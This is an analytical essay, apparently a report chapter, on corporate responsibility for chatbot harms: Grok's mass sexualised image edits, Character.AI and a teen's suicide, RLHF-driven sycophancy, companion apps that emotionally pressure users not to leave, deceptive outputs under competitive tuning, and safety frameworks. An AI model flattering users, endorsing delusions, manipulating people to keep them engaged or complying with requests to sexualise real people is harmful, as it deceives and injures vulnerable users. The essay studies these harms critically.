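There is weak evidence of concealment. A parent who relied on the policies Stone described would have been wrong about what the internal rules allowed. New Mexico also accused Meta of withholding records about its chatbots and opposing a subpoena for Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher. Sattizahn says Meta's lawyers interfered with research on young people's safety. Meta replied that the records and his testimony were irrelevant, according to Briefly's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*. Companies in lawsuits often resist handing over documents, even harmless ones.

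### How Grok came to undress strangers

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and the social network X came under one holding company in March 2025. xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers users publicly through an account on X. From spring 2025 users could ask this account to alter a photograph, and in July xAI gave it a better image model that preserved the person's likeness. On 23 and 24 December xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people. Users began asking Grok to put women and children in bikinis or sexual poses, and it posted the results publicly.

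*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The newspaper estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. It based this estimate on 525,000 of the images, using one AI model to find women and another to judge whether the image was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand.

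The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million produced from 29 December to 8 January. It classed about 65% of the sample as sexualised, which implies a total of about three million. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of about 23,000. Because that estimate is based on only 101 images, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

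The group's broad definition included people in underwear or swimwear, and Particle's *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the group did not assess whether they had agreed to the edits. Some of the three million images may therefore have shown willing adults. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but that figure is an estimate, not a minimum, and some of the images may not meet the legal definition.

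The group is also a longtime opponent of Musk, who sued it in 2023, but others found much the same thing. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed a separate set of more than 20,000 images and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing. Even the lowest estimate is more than a million images in nine days.

Most of the people harmed weren't using Grok. Some used X, and so were customers of Musk's companies, while others had only been photographed. They had even less opportunity to accept the risk than someone who chats with an AI companion.

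### What xAI knew, and when

The best evidence comes from the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a report on whether the companies had broken Canada's privacy law. Before the scandal, xAI had assessed Grok's privacy risks in writing. The company noted that someone could use the system to make photorealistic images "for the purpose of sexual exploitation", but rated the occasional production of sexualised fakes as a low risk because of its existing safeguards. It did not consider that large numbers of users might do this at once, and it did not separately assess Grok's account on X, where the images would be public.

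That document shows foresight and poor judgement about probability, which by itself looks like negligence. But safety teams at X repeatedly gave managers a more specific warning, that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post report by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin based partly on unnamed former employees. A person who worked on the image generator said that requests to undress someone had been common since the spring and that Grok complied about 90% of the time. In June 2025 a post on X about such requests got more than 27 million views. If these accounts are accurate, the December button worsened a problem that xAI's staff had been seeing for months.

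According to the same report, xAI at first told staff to skip sexual material when labelling data, so that Grok would not learn to make it. By the summer of 2025 it had dropped that rule, and one worker was told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. xAI's safety team, which was responsible for preventing major harms, had two or three people for most of the year, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. Herald Business puts the team at about six people at the end of 2025, so it may have grown by then, but it was still very small.

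Reports about Musk's own attitude are consistent, but most of their sources are anonymous. A CNN report carried by KEYT cites one source who said that Musk "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image tool at a meeting in the weeks before the scandal. Another said that staff had consistently raised concerns with Musk about inappropriate content. A former employee quoted in Futurism's *Safety Last* said that "safety means censorship, in a sense, to him". When people complained that xAI had no safety department, Musk replied that safety is everyone's job and that Tesla manages without such a team. That can work if someone has the time and authority to stop a release, but the Post found that X's safety staff had trouble working out whom to contact at xAI.

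Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, has given a similar account under his own name. He alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). His lawsuit could produce sworn testimony and emails, which would be much better evidence than unnamed sources.

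X and xAI told the Canadian regulator that they became aware of the sexual images on 28 December and started a crisis protocol that day. The campaign group's sample began on 29 December, so all of the estimated three million images came after the companies knew. The argument over who knew what before December therefore matters less. On 31 December Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and demand for such edits rose sharply. It isn't known whether anyone had told him about the crisis protocol by then. He was entitled to make fun of himself, but it was reckless for the owner to do this while his staff were trying to contain the problem.

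The companies say that they began searching for and removing illegal images at once, and they blame "adversarial users" who got round the filters with innocent-sounding words. Building a better filter takes time, but xAI could have switched off image editing on one account on 28 December while it worked on the filter. Ordinary users would have lost a new feature for a few days. So xAI's conduct in those days looks more like conscious disregard than anything in its earlier paperwork does.

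### What xAI changed, and what regulators found

On 8 January xAI tried to stop Grok's account from making sexualised fakes of identifiable people, and it limited the account's image generation to paying subscribers. Critics said this did not solve the problem (Fortune, 2026), and some accused the company of charging for abuse. On 14 January xAI extended the block to Grok's app and website. The Times and the Post both later found that users could still make sexual images in private, and the Post found that in the United States these could include real people in revealing clothes.

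Musk said in January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". That may have been literally true, since most of the images in dispute showed people in some clothing. But it would have badly misled anyone who took it to mean that Grok had not produced sexualised images of children. On 28 December, Grok's account had posted an apology for an image of two girls, aged perhaps 12 to 16, in "sexualized attire".

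In March X told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that violations had fallen by about half. The commissioner pointed out that nobody knew how many there had been to begin with. He found that X and xAI had broken the law, that their response was late and insufficient, and that they could have built in strong safeguards before launch at a comparable cost. The companies disagreed, saying that they were taking all reasonable steps and that users bear primary responsibility for what they generate. They declined to suspend the image tool but promised independent audits. The commissioner has no power to order them to do more.

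In March 2026 the Amsterdam District Court banned X and xAI from using Grok to undress Dutch residents without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 a day up to €10 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The judge accepted that X had done some work but thought it unclear whether the changes were effective, The Record reported. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, had reached the decision phase of its own investigation by October, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The article also cites Reuters' finding that Grok still made sexualised images when users said that the subject had not consented.

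The European Commission's investigation was still open in December. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found that X had published three annual reports on the risks of its service without assessing Grok in any of them, and that in one it called the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Omitting Grok was poor risk assessment and kept the public from learning about a danger, but it doesn't prove that anyone was hiding what they knew. In the United States, lawyers for three victims allege that xAI knowingly refused protections that every other major AI company uses (Lieff Cabraser announced the suit in March 2026). The Canadian findings support the claim that xAI's safeguards were inadequate, but the lawyers still have to prove that the company acted knowingly.

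### Character.AI and Google

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, the founders of Character.AI, built a chatbot at Google that the company would not release. Shazeer later said Google was afraid of harming its brand. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Google executives had also told them, at least once, that the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The two men left in 2021 and opened Character.AI to the public the following year.

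Google's refusal was a rather general warning. Both men also co-wrote a paper, published by Google in January 2022, about LaMDA, the later version of their chatbot. The paper warned, also in general terms, that people might not realise they were talking to a machine, or might attribute a personality to it, and that someone could use this to deceive or manipulate them. Anyone who thought that through should have worried about lonely teenagers. But the paper does not mention suicide or dependence, and as far as the public knows, neither did Google's objections.

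Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using Character.AI in April 2023. He grew attached to a chatbot based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones* and told it that he thought about killing himself. Messages that his mother, Megan Garcia, made public show that the chatbot at one point urged him not to hurt himself, but also kept sending him romantic messages. In their last exchange, he asked what would happen if he came home right away, and the chatbot encouraged him to. He died by suicide moments later, in February 2024.

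A filter that searched for mentions of suicide would have missed those final words, but it would have flagged his earlier messages. Character.AI invited 13-year-olds to confide in invented friends, so it should have been looking for such messages. There is no public evidence that anyone at the company had read his conversations or knew that he existed, so his mother's case is strongest on what the founders should have anticipated.

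Character.AI said that it was heartbroken by Setzer's death. It pointed to the notice above every chat saying that everything characters say is made up. It also said that Setzer had rewritten some of the character's replies to make them sexually explicit. If he did, that answers part of the complaint about sexual content, but not the complaint about how the character responded to suicidal thoughts. The notice also does little to protect a user who loves a character despite knowing that it is invented.

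In October 2024, the week that Garcia sued, Character.AI announced that it had recently added a pop-up directing users to a suicide helpline when they mentioned self-harm. It introduced a separate model for teenagers that December and weekly reports for parents in March 2025. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, and did so the following month. It said that under-18s were less than a tenth of its users, and explained the decision by citing questions from regulators and news reports about how teenagers are affected even when content controls work perfectly.

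The delay in adding the helpline pop-up is the hardest of these to excuse. The pop-up was cheap, other internet companies had used something similar for years, and it would have annoyed almost nobody. Banning teenagers from chatting with the characters was a much bigger sacrifice, and there was a respectable argument against it, because some teenagers found the characters a comfort. A company that takes such a step after a lawsuit hasn't admitted that it should have done so at launch. If courts treated every later improvement as an admission, companies would have a reason not to make improvements.

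Google had thought the founders' chatbot too risky to release under its own name, but in August 2024 it paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire both men. Google says that the companies are separate and that it had no role in designing or managing Character.AI's models. The deal shows that a company can profit from a product it had judged unready without having to release it. Because the deal came six months after Setzer's death but two months before his mother sued, it doesn't establish that Google knew about him. The lawsuit was settled in January 2026, so no jury decided how much either company knew.

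### Permission, removal and neglect

Meta's standards, xAI's dropped rule and Character.AI's early warnings involve different kinds of fault and prove different things. A company's written permission for something is direct evidence that it knew the conduct could happen, but doesn't show who agreed to it or whether they expected children to be hurt.

Removing a safeguard is evidence that someone once thought it necessary. A company may still have a good reason to remove one, as OpenAI arguably did when it told ChatGPT to keep talking to suicidal users instead of refusing. xAI has not offered a comparable reason for training Grok on sexual material after telling staff to avoid it, although companies can legally sell adult content. The trouble came when xAI combined Grok's ability to produce sexual material with an image editor that worked on photographs of strangers.

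A neglected warning is the weakest evidence by itself, and some warnings are much weaker than others. Shazeer learned much less from Google's doubts about a chatbot's safety than xAI learned on 28 December from the images on X. The table lists the main evidence, and its type, for the five claims in each case.

| Claim | Meta | xAI | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| General foresight | **Admission:** Zuckerberg says that products sometimes go wrong | **Document:** xAI's assessment foresaw images for sexual exploitation | **Document:** the founders' paper at Google foresaw that users could be deceived or manipulated |
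| Specific warning | **Document, cited by the state:** Clegg warned about teenagers | **Admission:** the companies knew by 28 December. **Press report:** staff had warned earlier | **Press report:** Google had doubts about safety. Nothing public shows a warning about Setzer |
| Available remedy | **Document:** staff pushed for parental controls | **Regulator's finding:** strong safeguards were possible at comparable cost | **Inference from later conduct:** the company added a helpline pop-up |
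| Trade-off | **Document, at second hand:** Zuckerberg rejected the controls. **Press report:** he found safe chatbots boring | **Press report:** Musk objected to restrictions | **Admission:** Shazeer wanted to launch before solving "all the problems", but probably meant technical ones |
| Concealment | **Document:** internal rules contradicted the policies Meta described. **Allegation:** it withheld records | **Document:** X's risk reports left out Grok, which doesn't prove intent | **Allegation:** Garcia said that the company misled users. It displayed a notice that characters were fictional |

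## What do user metrics, revenue and competition reward?

OpenAI released its most flattering version of GPT-4o because users liked it and came back to it more often. An executive can approve a product like this without wanting anyone to get hurt, because her metrics improve even while it harms a few customers. User ratings reward flattery up to a point, growth targets reward frequent use, and competition rewards early release. These pressures explain a hurried launch better than they explain why a company would leave a known fault in a product for months.

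### How approval trains flattery

A chatbot can learn to flatter without anyone asking it to, through a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its makers start with a model that already writes fluent answers. People compare pairs of its answers and pick the one they prefer. Engineers then train a second program, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people tend to pick. Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that it writes high-scoring answers more often.

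Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when tuning a chatbot on people's preferences (RLHF) makes it more sycophantic. In the most common version of RLHF, engineers assume that people prefer an answer with score a to one with score b with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). Suppose a user states a false belief, and before tuning the chatbot agrees with him 20% of the time and otherwise corrects him. If people prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, its score is 0.405 higher. Tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.405β), where β measures how hard the engineers push for high scores. At β = 5 the odds rise 7.6-fold, so a slight preference among users leads the chatbot to agree about 65% of the time. If people had preferred the correction by the same margin, agreement would have fallen to about 3%.

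RLHF therefore increases flattery where people like it and reduces it where they would rather be corrected. To find out how often each happens, Shapira and his colleagues took factual questions, added a mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. They scored the answers with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they selected the top-scoring answer from larger and larger batches, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. The reward models used to train commercial chatbots may be better or worse.

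When a company trains a model on ratings from its own customers, the person who asked the question also judges the answer. Someone who holds a false belief will probably prefer an answer that agrees with it, whereas an independent judge might not. Shapira and his colleagues suspect that this makes models more sycophantic, but they did not test it. OpenAI relied heavily on such ratings to train GPT-4o, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Staff called this "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on it improved little in internal tests of science and reasoning.

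OpenAI gave users' ratings more weight for HH, its April 2025 update. After investigating the update, it concluded that its changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found similar evidence for a rival chatbot, Anthropic's Claude. The study used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for those in which Claude might distort users' beliefs or take over their moral judgements or decisions. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, most often because Claude endorsed what the user already believed. Users gave a thumbs-up to the flagged conversations more often than to conversations in general. A company that trained its chatbot on raw user approval would therefore teach it to have more of these conversations.

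Engineers can correct for this by subtracting a penalty from the score whenever the chatbot agrees with a false belief. Shapira and his colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that would stop tuning from adding any sycophancy. Detecting agreement reliably is hard, since a chatbot can endorse a belief just by answering a loaded question. Even so, an executive who knows how her chatbot was trained can't reasonably regard its flattery as an accident.

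### What users like, and what it does to them

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, March 2026; first version posted October 2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested whether people like flattery even when it leads them astray. Across 11 leading models, they found that AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When they gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

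In their most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot, which either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. People with the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in a quarrel, 75% of those with the disapproving chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the flattering one.

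Cheng and her colleagues had no neutral chatbot in these experiments, so part of the difference may come from people's dislike of being told off. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social contact than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with other people.

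The team then let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with about a third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

The best evidence against a market for flattery is Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,500 people a range of economic decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and most then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought people who leaned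 in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the chatbot to drive these people further apart.

Users found a version less useful and less enjoyable when it had instructions to be even more sycophantic. There was weaker evidence that they were also less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

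These results are consistent if people want some flattery but soon tire of it, and if they want more of it after a quarrel than when choosing investments. HH apparently flattered users too much, because they began to complain within days, which is reassuring about the average customer. But the amount of flattery that most people enjoy may still be dangerous for people with delusions, who have almost no influence on the average. By OpenAI's figure, 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a change could harm all of them and still easily win an A/B test, and they might even prefer it themselves.

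A company can get different answers by asking users a better question. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) had people compare a model's original answers with those of a retrained version. People preferred the originals when asked only for their immediate preference. When asked to take self-discovery into account, they chose the retrained version significantly more often, though not by a clear majority. OpenAI took a step in this direction after withdrawing HH, when it said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

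### Apps that discourage goodbyes

Some AI companion apps go beyond flattery and try to stop users from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six. In 200 trials per app, the researchers used GPT-4o to write a short, friendly conversation with the app, said goodbye and recorded the reply. Two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. PolyBuzz responded manipulatively to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never did.

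To test whether such replies work, the team had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with one of six replies, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
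| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer. Curiosity and anger explained much of the effect, and enjoyment explained none of it. Of 250 sampled people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. In another experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app, criticise it to others and hold the company legally liable. A manager who looked only at minutes of use would see an improvement and miss these effects.

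The audit doesn't show that anyone at these companies asked for clingy replies. A model trained on romantic fiction might generate pleas for a user to stay without being instructed to. Unlike most of the other companies, Flourish is a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. One app is too few to show that the business model caused the difference in behaviour, but Flourish does show that an AI companion can say goodbye politely. Any executive at the other companies could have found the problem by using her own product for an afternoon.

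### Daily users, subscriptions and advertising

In early 2023 Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT at OpenAI, hired an audience measurement company to track how many people used it each hour, day, week and month. He told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT. By April 2025 the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

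The way a company charges affects how much it gains from heavy use. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot brings in the same revenue whether he uses it for ten minutes a day or five hours, but the five hours cost the company much more in computing. The most profitable subscriber is therefore one who uses the chatbot a little and keeps renewing. Subscriptions can still reward dependence, because someone who thinks of a chatbot as his closest friend is unlikely to cancel. Advertising makes long sessions more valuable, because every extra conversation is another chance to show an advertisement. By February 2026 OpenAI had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT, while Anthropic had promised to keep its chatbot free of them, according to Business Today (2026).

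Investors care more about growth than about this year's revenue. They valued OpenAI at $500 billion in late 2025, which makes sense only if ChatGPT goes on to earn far more than it did then. So when Turley declared a Code Orange that October, he was responding partly to a threat to the company's value. He told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the message to the reporters.

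As far as the public knows, nobody wrote that ChatGPT should become less safe, and OpenAI could reach the 5% goal with faster answers or a better product for students. However, someone who opens ChatGPT every day adds seven times as much to the average daily count as someone who opens it once a week, even if the daily user is dependent on it and the weekly user got everything she needed. Turley also told staff in his message that a safer version had proved less popular, which suggested an obvious way they might raise the count. Altman promised to relax ChatGPT's restrictions in the same month. The timing suggests a connection, but he had another reason, since many users had complained that GPT-5 was cold.

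OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said the company pays attention to whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits probably do show this for most people, but they are least reliable as a sign of usefulness for the vulnerable minority. OpenAI's own study with MIT had already found that the heaviest users were more dependent on ChatGPT.

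In December Altman raised OpenAI's alert level to "code red". He told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT and delay work on advertising and shopping agents, Platformer reported. Google's Gemini had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, while ChatGPT's usage had levelled off. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said the purpose was to improve a few areas of the models faster, according to Fortune (2025). Delaying advertising cost OpenAI money in the short run, so Altman evidently cared more about keeping users than about earning money from them immediately.

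The Wall Street Journal also reported that Altman's memo referred to user signals of the kind used to train GPT-4o. This is the most worrying part of the episode, because OpenAI had blamed such signals for HH's flattery seven months earlier. But OpenAI had also promised after HH to test for sycophancy and to block launches over bad behaviour "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". If it kept that promise during the code red, its staff could use the signals fairly safely. Its launch records from that winter would show whether it ever blocked a model for sycophancy despite good A/B results.

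### The race to release

Competition may also leave less time to find faults. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models, down from several months previously. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That is a fair answer for tests that a computer can run overnight, but some faults appear only after people have used a model for weeks. OpenAI was under the same pressure when it spent a single week testing GPT-4o for catastrophic risks, although its testing team said that a week had been enough.

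A simple game shows why a company might rush even if everyone, including its own managers, would prefer more testing. Two firms are ready to launch similar chatbots. Each can test properly or rush. A firm that launches alone earns 10, a firm that launches at the same time as its rival earns 5, and a firm that launches late earns 0. A rushed chatbot does 12 worth of harm to users, but only 3 of that comes back to the firm, through lost customers, bad publicity or compensation. The firm's profits are:

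| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm tests** | 5 | 0 |
| **Firm rushes** | 10 − 3 = 7 | 5 − 3 = 2 |

If its rival tests, a firm earns 7 by rushing and 5 by testing. If its rival rushes, it earns 2 by rushing and 0 by testing. Both firms therefore rush and earn 2 each, though they would have earned 5 each if both had tested, and their users suffer harm worth 24. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each manager may know that the harm is coming and sincerely wish that both firms would slow down.

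Rushing gains a firm 5 in revenue whatever its rival does, so it stops being profitable once the firm bears more than 5 of the 12 in harm. Society can therefore change companies' behaviour by making them pay for only part of the harm, though that part has to be well over 3.

The game exaggerates the pressure, partly because a firm that launches late seldom ends up with nothing. Gemini gained 200 million monthly users in three months of 2025, long after ChatGPT had become widely known. If the early firm earned 7 and the late one 3, rushing would gain only 2 in revenue, and a cost of 3 would deter it.

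Second, AI companies launch products repeatedly. Suppose each firm tests as long as its rival does, but rushes every launch after the rival rushes once. A firm that rushes first gains 2 now but loses 3 in every later round, so testing is the better choice if each round has more than a 40% chance of being followed by another. But this kind of truce works only if each firm can tell whether the other has tested, and outsiders usually see only the launch date. It also gets harder to maintain as more companies join.

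Competition can also make the product itself more deceptive. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tuned language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the researchers told the models to stay truthful. Real audiences may be harder to fool than simulated ones, or may later punish whoever deceived them, as users of clingy companion apps said they would.

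### What pushes the other way

In the game, the outcome depends on how much of the harm the company bears. It bears some through damage to its reputation, but a company's reputation seems to suffer much more from faults that annoy many people than from faults that badly hurt a few. Embarrassment over HH was enough to make OpenAI withdraw it within days, but everyone could see HH's flattery. Most people never see a chatbot endorse somebody else's delusion, and ChatGPT kept gaining users despite several lawsuits over deaths.

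Business customers are harder to please with flattery. A company that pays for a coding agent loses money if the agent praises bad code, and it can measure the agent's work. This market is increasingly valuable. Altman told staff in February 2026 that use of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, had grown by 50%, Business Today reported. But a bank that buys ChatGPT for its analysts won't notice how it talks to lonely teenagers. OpenAI could also offer businesses a blunt version and everyone else a friendly one.

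Insurers could charge careless AI companies higher premiums. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. If an AI company can't insure against such claims, it has to pay them itself, which should make it more careful. However, insurers can reward good testing only if they offer cover and can tell careful companies from careless ones.

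Staff have more power, because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown a few days later, though he may have been planning to anyway. Coxon was worried about AI that improves itself, and researchers who threaten to leave usually worry about similar dangers. An engineer who thinks ChatGPT is too agreeable is less likely to resign over it.

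A stock-market listing could make executives either more or less willing to accept harm to customers. Before selling shares to the public, a company has to disclose the serious risks it knows about, and investors can sue if it misleads them, so hiding those risks becomes more expensive. But a listed company also has to show growth every quarter, and a target like 5% more daily users would get even more attention. According to *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race* (Ingham, 2026), OpenAI has pushed its own listing into 2027. That delays both the disclosure and the quarterly pressure.

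A company's losses from harming individual users probably add up to a small share of the harm. Courts could raise that share by making companies pay more compensation.

### The 2026 calls for a slowdown

AI executives have long said that competition leaves them little choice. In an earlier essay, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", partly because authoritarian countries would keep developing it. In 2026 he and several rivals began asking for a slowdown, which gives a way to test whether competition really holds them back.

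Employees made the first large push for a slowdown. In July, more than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. One signer from OpenAI, Leo Gao, wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "at maximum speed for much longer", and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common (Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026).

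On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up, and calling for independent auditors. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him on social media the same day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) says that four companies that rarely agree on anything all endorsed safety over growth within nine hours.

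If competition constrains managers, we would expect them to call for an agreement, for rules, and for auditors to catch cheats. Managers in the game would each prefer that both firms test, since that would earn them 5 instead of 2, but neither would want to test alone. The employees' letter fits too, because its signers appealed to the government instead of just asking their own employers to slow down. A purely selfish manager would make the same request, so the calls are weak evidence of good intentions. The calls also don't change the payoffs in the game, where a firm that has praised testing in public still earns more by rushing.

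The calls are still an important admission, because Amodei and Pachocki both said, in effect, that the industry was moving faster than they thought safe. But they were talking about the abilities of future models. Slowing the development of more powerful AI would not stop a company from making its existing chatbot more flattering, and a company can drop a growth target without its rivals' consent.

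Antitrust law may make it harder for companies to cooperate. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The claim has some basis, because customers normally suffer when rivals agree to hold back better products, and executives could use safety as a pretext to avoid the expense of competing. But publicly agreeing with a competitor's opinion is very different from signing a deal with him. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said that safety work need not wait for an exemption. He was right about anything a company can do by itself, such as testing ChatGPT for another month, though fear of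 antitrust law is a good reason not to agree on a launch date with Google.

Critics in government saw a different selfish motive. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), a follow-up to his September essay, Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing of the most advanced models and let the government block risky training. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called this "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. Large companies can afford audits that would ruin a small one. The objection is strongest against rules that impose the same paperwork on every company, and weaker against rules that cover only the few companies training the most powerful models.

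The capture theory also has trouble explaining why Musk, who had taken OpenAI to court that spring, would support rules designed to protect the company. He might if all four companies feared newcomers more than each other. They would then probably favour rules that are expensive for small companies and resist rules that are expensive mainly for themselves, such as greater liability for injuries to their own users. Their lobbying on liability would be better evidence of their motives than their support for a slowdown.

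## Do the companies' own safety frameworks hold back releases?

The leading AI developers have all promised in their safety frameworks to withhold dangerous models, which should make it harder for them to rush one out when a rival is catching up. In 2026 OpenAI delayed its most powerful model partly because of such a promise. But the frameworks are about catastrophes, such as biological attacks and hacking on a huge scale, and do almost nothing to hold back a chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself or tells an ill man that his pills are poison.

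### From test to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold for hacking if, for example, it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target by itself. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

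Before a release, staff run automated tests for these abilities. They use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. If the results are unclear, they can ask outside experts to investigate. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, for instance by blocking dangerous requests or limiting access to trusted customers. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

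A lot depends on what "sufficiently minimize" means. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it had strengthened this requirement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, argues that the new version is better organised than the old one but not much of a commitment, because OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that the safeguards work. That is a fair criticism, since a company could follow these rules faithfully and still release a model that a more cautious company would withhold.

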